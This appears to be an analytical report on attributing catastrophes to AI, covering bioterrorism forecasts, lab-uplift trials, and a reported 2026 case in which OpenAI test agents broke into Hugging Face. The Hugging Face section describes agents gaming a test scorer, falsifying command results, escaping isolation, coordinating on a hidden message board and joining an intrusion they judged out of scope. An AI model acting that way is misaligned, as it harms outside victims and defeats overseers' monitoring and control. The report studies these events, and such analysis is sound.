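The 0.3% baseline is what experts expected when nobody specified a scenario, so it already includes their guesses about AI. If an expert saw a 10% chance that LLMs would match the virologists in time, and a 1.5% risk if they did, that possibility would account for 0.15 percentage points of the 0.3%. The risk if LLMs fell short would then be 0.15%/0.9, or about 0.17%, and the share of the 1.5% risk attributed to the ability would rise from 80% to 89%. Even this lower baseline includes the effect of 2025's chatbots, so the 80% and 89% measure the effect of one improvement in LLMs, not of AI as a whole.

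Forecasters also disagree widely, which the medians don't show. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey by the same institute of 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts). They estimated the risk that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a difference of at least 200 times.

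Dividing one median by another can also misrepresent what a typical expert believes. Suppose that in the virology scenario one expert's forecast rises from 0.1% to 1.5%, another's from 0.3% to 0.4% and a third's from 2% to 2.2%. The medians are 0.3% and 1.5%, as in the 2025 survey, so AI's share of the risk appears to be 80%. But the shares calculated from each expert's own forecasts are 93%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 25%. Researchers can avoid this by calculating each expert's share before taking the median.

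### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

Most participants in the 2025 survey thought LLMs would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. If experts had believed that this would raise the risk to 1.5%, their forecasts should have risen once they knew. Parry and colleagues' respondents answered later that year, and their median forecast was still 0.3%. They were a different group answering a slightly different question, so the comparison is loose. But one plausible explanation is that the earlier experts took a high test score as a sign of much more than the score itself.

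A conditional forecast is what someone would believe on learning that a condition holds, whereas a causal estimate is an estimate of what would happen if someone brought the condition about and changed nothing else. The two can differ greatly because a world with more capable chatbots is likely to differ in other ways too.

Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Fast progress brings cheap automated laboratories, which raise the yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. Chatbots add nothing to the risk, but they pass the virology test in 90% of fast futures and 10% of slow ones. A forecaster who learns that the chatbots passed should put the risk at 0.9 × 1.5% + 0.1 × 0.3%, or 1.38%, and one who learns that they failed should put it at 0.42%. The formula would attribute 70% of the risk to the chatbots' ability, although that ability caused none of it.

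The conditional forecast can also understate the harm from AI. If capable chatbots alarm governments into tightening laboratory security, the forecast combines the harm the chatbots would otherwise do with the benefit of the tighter security.

This matters because people want to use conditional forecasts to make decisions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of forecasts by AI models, presents conditional forecasts as a way to study how capabilities and policies "shape catastrophic risk". *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that regulators act on forecasts such as the probability of a biological disaster if a company deploys a model.

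That probability could be misleadingly low. Suppose half of new models have a flaw that raises the risk of a disaster from 0.1% to 2%, and the company deploys only models without the flaw. The probability of disaster given deployment is then 0.1%. But if the company skipped its checks and deployed every model, the average risk would be 1.05%, so a regulator would be wrong to conclude from the 0.1% figure that the company could safely skip them.

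A better question would describe two worlds that are identical until a certain date, when every developer in one of them blocks a particular kind of help. It would also specify what attackers could use instead. The 2025 survey's questions about safeguards come closest, since they describe actions that companies and governments could take. But an expert answering them might still assume that a government willing to require screening would also be better prepared for an epidemic.

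### Trials of AI assistance

Randomised trials avoid the problem of other differences between worlds, because chance decides who gets to use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the production of a virus. 77 of them could use the internet and leading LLMs whose filters for blocking dangerous requests were switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet.

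Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, LLMs could plausibly have made success anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. If they made it 2.6 times as likely, they would account for 62% of the successes in the group that had them, but if they made it a quarter as likely, they would have prevented most of the successes the group would otherwise have had. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term for such effects, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

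The LLM group did show signs of a smaller benefit, with higher success rates on four of the five tasks and generally more progress through the procedures. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, included no benefit.

A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), found a larger difference among far fewer people. Ten employees with no experience of such work tried to complete a common three-day procedure. Three of the five with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of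 the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what either group could have done alone.

LLMs helped much more when the work was entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. The LLMs alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that many participants did not use them well.

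One explanation for the contrast is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which is hard to learn from text. Participants in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) found that bad advice also contributed. One of the core tasks began with planning that participants could do on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group as having chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them completed the task, so manual work seemed to be the main obstacle. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked the participants' notebooks, however, they found that only 29 had used a workable plan in their final attempt.

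The success rate for the manual part may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). The people who found a workable plan may have been better in the laboratory, in which case the others would have succeeded less than 41% of the time even with good advice. Still, LLMs released in 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues identified, so a repeat of the trial could well find a larger effect.

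Trials quickly become outdated. One of the Active Site researchers, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), notes that companies released four new frontier models during the trial, and proposes running a new one about every six months. The trial cost $1.9 million. It tested only novices, and measuring how much AI helps teams of experts would be harder.

### From laboratory skill to an epidemic

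Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked respondents to predict them. The median forecast was that 27% of people with LLMs and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks, which would make 56% of the LLM group's successes attributable to AI. Virologists' predictions were less accurate than superforecasters'. After learning the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

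So experts overestimated how much LLMs would help novices in the laboratory, while the 2025 survey's participants underestimated how soon LLMs would pass the virology test. We can't infer from either mistake whether 80% is too high or too low, but both are reasons not to rely heavily on it.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine a future trial in which 25% of people with LLMs succeeded and only 5% of those without. The median forecast for a large outbreak then rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, slightly more than double, although success in the laboratory was five times as likely. The smaller increase makes sense if novices are only one source of the risk. Suppose novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3%, and accidents, trained scientists and governments account for the other 0.2. If AI makes novices five times as dangerous and changes nothing else, the total risk is 5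 × 0.1% + 0.2%, or 0.7%.

In this example, AI accounts for 0.4 of the 0.7 points, or 57%. If investigators know only that a human-caused epidemic has happened, 57% is a reasonable starting estimate of the probability that AI was a but-for cause, provided that AI never prevents such epidemics. The estimate rises to 80% if they trace the epidemic to a novice, because AI accounts for 0.4 of the 0.5 points from novices, and falls to zero if they trace it to an accident at a professional laboratory.

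*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* directly estimates the risk from lone attackers. In its scenario, AI helps attackers plan and raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack might then increase from 0.15% to 1.0%, in which case 85% of the risk would be attributable to AI. The report estimates 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or an average of about 1.4 million for each additional epidemic. Eleven experts and superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, with high uncertainty.

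An estimate of this kind is closer to a causal claim than a conditional forecast is, because it specifies what AI changes. It still depends on a guess about how many people would attempt an attack, and doubling that number roughly doubles the risk.

### The unresolved origin of COVID-19

Investigators may never find out how an epidemic started. Seven years after the first known cases of COVID-19 in Wuhan, China, scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about whether the virus reached people from animals or through a research-related accident. A World Health Organization advisory group concluded in June 2025 that most of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. Earlier that year, the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, with low confidence.

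The WHO's advisers said that China had not provided hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. Some evidence may no longer exist. The live wild mammals sold at the market linked to many early cases were gone by the time scientists began sampling there.

If a similar outbreak occurred in 2028, it might be impossible to tell whether it counted as the human-caused epidemic that forecasters had tried to predict. Attributing it to AI would also require evidence that AI had helped. Even if everyone agreed that a person had made the virus, its genome would probably not provide that evidence, because the same correct instructions produce the same virus whether they come from a chatbot or a textbook.

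Different records would answer different parts of the question.

| Record | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from early patients and from animals | Where the outbreak began, and perhaps which animal carried the virus | Whether researchers had handled the virus, if no animal source turns up |
| Laboratory notebooks, inventories and accident reports | Whether a laboratory had the virus and how it might have escaped | Whether AI influenced the work, unless staff recorded it |
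| Orders for synthetic DNA | Who bought material that could have been used | Who or what advised the buyer |
| Conversations with AI systems | What help a user asked for and received | Whether the user would have succeeded without it |

AI companies already find some relevant conversations. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases suggest that a company may know what someone asked without knowing who asked. Finding no suspicious conversations would also be weak evidence that AI played no part, because the attacker could have used another company's model or run one on a private computer.

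If investigators do find the attacker's conversations, trials can help interpret them. Suppose the attacker was a novice and a trial of the same model found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without. The starting estimate that AI was a but-for cause would again be 80%. That estimate should rise if the conversations show the model correcting an error that had delayed the attacker for weeks, and fall if they show it only summarising a manual the attacker already owned.

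Governments have other reasons to investigate. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats attribution as a form of deterrence, since people are less likely to attack if they expect to be caught. But deterrence mainly requires identifying the attacker, and a government could do that and punish them without learning whether the attack depended on AI.

COVID-19 also suggests that investigators should not depend on records held only by those who might be blamed. A law could require laboratories, DNA suppliers and AI companies to preserve relevant records as soon as health authorities report an unexplained outbreak, and to give copies to an independent body. Even that might be too late for AI companies, because an attacker might start asking questions a year before releasing a pathogen, and a company that deletes conversations after 30 days would no longer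 have those early conversations. Keeping every conversation for years would seriously intrude on privacy, so a more limited rule might cover only those that a company's filters had flagged as dangerous, although it would miss any dangerous requests that the filters failed to recognise.

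## Who caused the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An agent is a running copy of an AI model that works through a task step by step, using tools such as a command line. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone.

Investigators had the kind of records that might be missing after an epidemic. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files they sent one another. But in at least 96 transcripts, agents had falsified the results of some commands, though the cases METR found were only small and obvious tests. The three investigators also couldn't read everything in six days, so they delegated most of the reading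 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet.

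Agents with impossible tasks began leaving messages for one another in a shared system for installing software. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. Submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer, which they called "causal", would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not include.

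One of these efforts led to Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. METR concluded that their main motive was to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face thought they wanted answers to the test and said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Both motives were probably present. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, lists finding solutions to particular tasks among the agents' other reasons.

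Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. A few refused. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical."

### Actual causes

No single agent looks like a but-for cause of an attack by 700 agents, since the other 699 would have remained. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a broader definition in the early 2000s for cases like this. Under their definition, one particular event is an actual cause of another if both happened and the second would have depended on the first under some permitted change to the other facts. They restrict the permitted changes because otherwise almost anything would count as a cause.

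To apply the definition, an analyst lists the relevant facts and how each depends on the others. The analyst then holds some of them fixed, removes the suspected cause and checks whether the outcome still happens. Suppose a second agent would have found the Hugging Face credentials an hour later if the first had not, so the break-in would have happened anyway. The second agent did not in fact find them, and the analyst can hold that fact fixed. Without the first agent's discovery, nobody would then have the credentials and the break-in would not happen, so that discovery was an actual cause.

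When an event is overdetermined, meaning that more causes were present than it needed, testing whether something was a cause requires changing some other facts instead of only holding them fixed. Suppose the attack needed 100 agents, and any 100 of the 700 could have carried it out. If 600 had stayed out, the attack would have failed without any one of the remaining 100. Any agent could be among those 100, so all 700 are actual causes under the original form of the definition.

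### Degree of responsibility

Calling all 700 agents causes doesn't show how close each came to making the difference. Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a measure of this in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). An actual cause has a degree of responsibility of

1/(1 + k),

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for that cause to become decisive. Their example is an election. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and scores 1.

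In the example with 700 agents, k is 600 and each agent scores 1/601, or about 0.17%. If the attack had needed 650 agents, each would score 1/51, and if it had needed all 700, each would score 1. The scores are not shares of a total, so they add up to 1.16 in the first case and 700 in the last. The Shapley value does divide a total, and would give each of 700 identical agents 1/700 however many the attack needed.

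The real agents played very different parts. According to METR, the agent that found the credentials also found the first way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and another agent later gained the ability to run commands there. Hundreds joined only after that first discovery, so they could not have caused the initial entry, although they may have caused the intrusion to spread as far as it did. For the initial entry, a few agents may score 1 and most of the 700 score zero. A figure like 1/601 makes sense only for an outcome that depended on how many agents took part, such as how much of Hugging Face's infrastructure they reached in two and a half days.

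### One agent, one model or one company

The score also depends on what the analyst counts as one cause. About 665 of the 700 agents in the attack (95%) were copies of an internal research model, and about 35 (5%) were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. The table again assumes that any 100 agents would have been enough.

| Counted as one cause | Without it | Degree of responsibility |
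|---|---|---|
| One agent | The other 699 succeed | 1/601 |
| All 700 agents | No attack | 1 |
| The internal research model | The other 35 agents are too few | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | The other 665 agents succeed | 0 |
| OpenAI's decision to run the test | No attack | 1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scores zero as a model, even though each of its 35 agents scores 1/601. An analyst scoring individual agents can imagine that 600 of the others stayed out, which makes one Sol agent decisive. When scoring whole models, the analyst must keep or remove all 665 copies of the research model together. Sol's agents are unnecessary if those copies stay and too few if they go. If 30 agents were enough, either model could have carried out the break-in alone, and each would score 1/2.

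The research model's score of 1 also assumes that OpenAI would have run nothing in its place. If OpenAI would have given the same tasks to another model, the score depends on whether that model's agents would have attacked too. Some copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did, but they joined a message board that the research model's agents had set up, so their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done alone.

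Hugging Face could score 1 as well. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in its software, and without those flaws they might not have got in. Since the victim could get the same score as the company running the test, the measure is not a good way to decide who was at fault.

Chockler and Halpern therefore defined blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a party should have expected before it acted. If OpenAI's staff thought there was a 1% chance that restarting the test would lead to an attack on another company, and that their decision would be decisive in that case, their degree of blame is 0.01. If the warnings they had received should have led them to expect a 20% chance, their blame by that standard is 0.2, although OpenAI's causal role in the break-in is the same.

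### What California alleges

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues mainly that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes protections during testing, and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

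OpenAI has conceded that it should have responded faster to some early signals. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents crashed the shared software system. Security staff rebuilt it, inadvertently erasing the message board, and the tests resumed. OpenAI says the leaders handling that incident did not know about the board or understand its importance.

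Whether anyone could have foreseen the attack depends on how specifically one describes it. AI models have been cheating on tests for at least a decade, and OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet. It was much harder to predict that hundreds of agents would cooperate for days against an outside company. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. This test favours California.

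OpenAI would have difficulty making the usual argument that a later crime broke the causal chain and that it was therefore not a proximate cause. No human criminal came between OpenAI and Hugging Face, and the law does not treat an AI agent as a person whose free choice could relieve its developer of liability. OpenAI is more like the guards in *Dorset Yacht*, who were supposed to prevent an escape, than the fertiliser companies sued after the Oklahoma City bombing.

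OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The reply may help OpenAI argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it does not help on foreseeability, since OpenAI could have expected a danger that every major lab had identified.

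The two sides also differ on how OpenAI discovered the attack. According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's August account, its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and staff connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and then notified Hugging Face. In both accounts, the discovery came too late to prevent the break-in.

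California could win part of its case without proving what caused the break-in. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, and that claim depends on what the company said and knew. Xinhua reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Class-level attribution needs those details, because nobody can tell how many incidents monitoring would have prevented without knowing what monitoring was in place each time.

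The penalty also depends on what counts as one violation. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, and $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million misled users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it operates.

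### Would safeguards have stopped it?

California's argument implies a baseline in which OpenAI ran the same test with better safeguards. OpenAI normally uses AI to monitor the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it did not do so in these tests. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff would then have stopped the test, the lack of monitoring was a but-for cause of the break-in.

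An alert alone might not have been enough, because staff had responded to the crash in early July and then let the tests resume. OpenAI had also used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitors, so the result may overstate what the monitors of early July would have caught. But the result helps California prove causation, and OpenAI has little reason to invent evidence against itself, though it does have a reason to persuade the public that its current safeguards work.

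OpenAI also measured how often agents tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. By the formula for the attributable fraction, the absence of those protections would account for more than 99% of the attempts in those cases.

However, that figure is a rate per agent, and OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. A hundredfold reduction would have turned 700 attackers into about seven. Seven might have been enough, since one agent found both the credentials and the first way in. But so few agents might never have formed a group, and then the protections would have prevented the whole attack. Rerunning the full test with and without the protections would help show which is more likely, but rerunning one agent at a time would not, because the agents influenced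 one another.

Outsiders have not been able to test what safeguards would have prevented. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and its investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. So far, the main public evidence on this question comes from OpenAI, whose own responsibility is at issue.

### Whom people blame

Bonta said at a press conference that OpenAI was responsible and rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). But in the first of Carro and Lagnado's experiments on the fictional bank hack, participants on average blamed the AI more than the user. In that scenario, the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack. The 50 participants gave the AI an average causal rating of 80.4 out of 100 and the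 user 42.2. For blame, the averages were 78.4 and 45.

Later experiments varied who chose the goal, who chose the method and who did the hacking. The table gives average causal ratings.

| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82 | 62 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 83 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 92 | Under 30 |

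Autonomy raised the AI's rating, but the AI scored no higher when it chose both the goal and the method than when it chose only the method. Swapping the roles showed that humans were rated higher than AIs for the same actions. A human who chose to hack after a vague request for money was rated 92, and an AI that did the same was rated about 80. A human who made the vague request was rated about 51, and an AI less than 30.

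The experiment that added a developer is the closest to California's case. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had never run the tests. Participants gave the developer similar ratings for causation and blame in both versions. They would probably have judged OpenAI about equally harshly whether it ignored warnings or missed them, though California's lawyers may work hard to show that it ignored them.

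Ratings also changed with how many parts the story divided the AI into. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. An account of the Hugging Face attack that describes 700 agents with different roles might similarly draw attention away from the people who launched them.

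None of the stories closely matches that attack, in which OpenAI was both the developer and the user, and hundreds of agents influenced one another. The experiments are also weak evidence of how a court would decide. An AI system can't be a defendant, so a judge who agreed that it was 80% of the way to being the full cause would still have to choose among people and companies. Participants received no legal instructions, heard no opposing arguments and saw no conflicting evidence. Judges, not juries, usually decide claims under the California law on unfair business practices, so the views of ordinary people are even less relevant. Carro and Lagnado argue that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense. If so, their results may matter most for juries in other AI cases and for politicians deciding whom to regulate.

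### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism covered in November, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

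The importance of that tool is disputed. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was the only new element in the theft and that the other steps needed no AI. Because the tool belonged to Binance, Segal thought Binance's use of AI mattered more than the attackers'.

The hijacking could be new without being necessary for the theft. If hijacking the tool was the only way the hackers could reach the money, it was a but-for cause, even if the rest of their methods were old. If they had another way in and would have used it, removing the tool would not have protected Binance. The hijacking would still be an actual cause under Halpern and Pearl's definition, because it was part of the route the hackers took.

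Another possibility is that the tool only made the theft larger. If the hackers could have stolen $2 billion without it, the hijacking accounts for the other $4.3 billion, or 68% of the loss. To find out which possibility is true, investigators would need to know what the tool had permission to do, which other accounts the hackers controlled, and how much money they could have moved through those accounts.

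Removing AI has a much clearer effect in the Hugging Face case. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to break into Hugging Face, so there would have been no attacker without the agents. Removing Binance's tool would still leave a group of skilled thieves who had already spent months preparing.

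## How forecasting questions define a catastrophe caused by AI

Forecasters have to decide what counts as a cause before any catastrophe happens, whereas investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could read the agents' messages first. Anyone asking for the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 has to write resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no, and other people may have to apply them 70 years later.

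The best-known attempt is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who summarised its AI results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. One question was about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave this a 2.13% chance by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 12%.

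### The tournament's one-year rule

The answer could be yes only if AI was the direct or proximate cause of the deaths. This covered events that would have been extremely unlikely without AI's substantial involvement within the year before. Unlike a court's test for proximate cause, the rule did not depend on whether the harm was foreseeable or whether a later crime broke the causal chain. It also did not matter whether a competitor's model would have given the same help, because the rule referred to AI as a whole.

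"Extremely unlikely" can be read in two ways. The resolver (the person who decides the answer) could judge how likely the catastrophe was without AI as of the start of the year. Suppose the yearly chance of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity is 0.5% without AI and 0.6% with it. Every such war would then pass this part of the test, because 0.5% is extremely unlikely, even though five in six would have happened anyway. Alternatively, the resolver could take as given everything else that had happened by the day of the war, such as a border clash, and consider whether war would still have followed without AI. This second reading is close to the ordinary but-for test and is probably what the organisers intended.

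A war meets the rule if an AI warning system reports missiles that don't exist and a president launches a counterattack within minutes, provided that the president would not have attacked anyway. If AI only chose targets in a war that people had started, the war meets the rule only if AI raised the death toll above the 10% threshold. For example, if the war would have killed 9% of humanity without AI and kills 11% with it, AI is a but-for cause of the catastrophe as the tournament defined it, although it accounts for only 2 of the 11 percentage points.

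The one-year limit makes a question hard to resolve when AI's influence is slow. Suppose that in 2035 AI makes missile submarines easy to track, nuclear powers put their forces on high alert, and in 2040 an officer misreads a radar screen and starts a war. The tracking software was still running in 2039, so AI was involved within the year. But switching it off in 2039 might not have led the nuclear powers to lower their alert in time. A resolver who imagines removing only the last year's AI would probably answer no, while one who imagines a world that never had the software might answer yes.

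The one-year limit can exclude the most important cause when AI designs a pathogen. If AI designs a virus in 2040 and someone releases it in 2044, the design falls outside the limit. The answer could still be yes for another reason, such as an AI monitoring system missing the outbreak. Even if someone releases the virus immediately, the design might not count if the "event" is the moment when deaths pass 10%, because that could happen in the epidemic's third year.

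Slow political decline fits the rule worst. A government that stops responding to its citizens might kill no one, and then there is nothing to resolve. If the society eventually collapses and a tenth of humanity starves, AI may by then have run its courts, farms and tax offices for 20 years. Removing AI for only the final year could itself have caused the collapse, so the catastrophe would not have been unlikely without AI. The question would still resolve as no even if those 20 years of dependence were the main reason for the famine.

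Kasirzadeh notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that Toby Ord took a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", and the tournament's question fits that definition. Sienicki and Sienicki treat permanent disempowerment without a catastrophe as a separate branch with its own probability, and that branch would need a separate question.

The time limit prevents resolvers from tracing a war in 2090 to almost any software from the previous half-century. But time is a poor measure of how important AI's contribution was. A limit on the number of human decisions between that contribution and the deaths would also be crude, but it would at least treat a virus released in 2044 like one released in 2040.

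Forecasters may also have interpreted the rule differently. For dates after 2030, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring, because they could not wait until 2100 to check the forecasts against events. This gave participants a reason to interpret an ambiguous rule as they thought others would, but it did not show them which interpretation a resolver would choose.

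### Other ways to word the cause

For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, which treat causation in very different ways.

| Question | What has to happen | Link to AI | Who decides on the link |
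|---|---|---|---|
| HS40 | A large company causes $10 billion of damage or 1,000 deaths, then similar harm follows within five years | The harm would not have occurred without the company's AI | A panel of experts |
| CX50 | AI causes more than a million deaths within a year, and the world responds inadequately | No human in at least nominal control of the AI's decisions intended the deaths | A panel of experts |
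| PV50 | AI causes 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage, and a leading expert expects the largest models to remain hard to interpret | Analysts cannot attribute the incident entirely to human error or malice | Whoever analyses the incident |
| HS50 | Rich Americans give much less to charity, corruption worsens in the US or EU, or autocracy spreads | None | Nobody |

HS40 is the closest to a but-for test, but it leaves the panel to imagine what the company would have used instead of AI. Suppose a taxi company's self-driving cars kill 1,000 people in a year, and human drivers would have killed 2,000 different people. The panel could defend either answer, because the 1,000 victims would have lived without AI, but the company would still have caused at least 1,000 deaths. HS40 also misses overdetermined harm, as in the example of the 20 funds that used the same model, where no single company's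 AI was necessary.

CX50 depends on intention, so it would exclude a mass murder that a terrorist planned with a chatbot. The war that begins with a false alarm is less clear, because the president intended to kill people in the counterattack. The answer there depends on whether the president had "nominal control" over the warning system. CX50 also requires that within two years, governments have reduced the chance of a similar incident in the following three years by less than 10%. If AI killed two million people and governments then reduced that chance by 10% or more, the answer would still be no, so a low forecast doesn't mean that such deaths are unlikely.

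The wording of PV50 can be read to include almost everything or almost nothing. Under Rothman and Greenland's model of component causes, hardly any incident is due entirely to one factor, so nearly every serious failure that involves AI would count. But an analyst can also trace any failure of an AI system to the people who built, bought or trusted it, and then no failure would count. The conflicting headlines about the Minab school strike show how easily analysts could disagree.

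HS50 avoids these arguments because it contains no causal claim. Anyone can resolve it from published statistics, but a tax change that discourages donations could be enough to make it resolve yes. It is still useful if forecasters also estimate how much a yes would change their view of the risk from AI.

McCaslin and colleagues had eight superforecasters make such estimates for 23 questions, ten of them from existing forecasting platforms. CX50 ranked as the most informative question and HS50 ranked 13th, but the questions differ in much more than their causal wording.

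Three other questions in the set show further possibilities:

- HS30b combines a highly capable AI system with a decline in social institutions, such as a net two million people moving from democratic to autocratic rule. It needs no connection between them, so AI only has to be present.
- JC70 requires AI to have played a "major role" in developing a biological weapon that a state uses in war. It has no one-year limit, so a virus designed in 2040 and released in 2044 could count.
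- HB30 can resolve as yes if an official of a nuclear power states that the country's AI caused a nuclear incident. This is easy to check, but a government might blame software to protect its generals.

Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked instead about a catastrophe "due to an artificial intelligence failure-mode" that reduces the population by more than 10%. Hadshar lists the site's forecast for 2100 as 3.99%. A chatbot that helps a terrorist has clearly failed if its developer trained it to refuse. If the developer never tried to prevent such help, one could argue that the chatbot worked as designed. The same advice, leading to the same deaths, might therefore count as an AI failure only if the developer had tried to prevent it.

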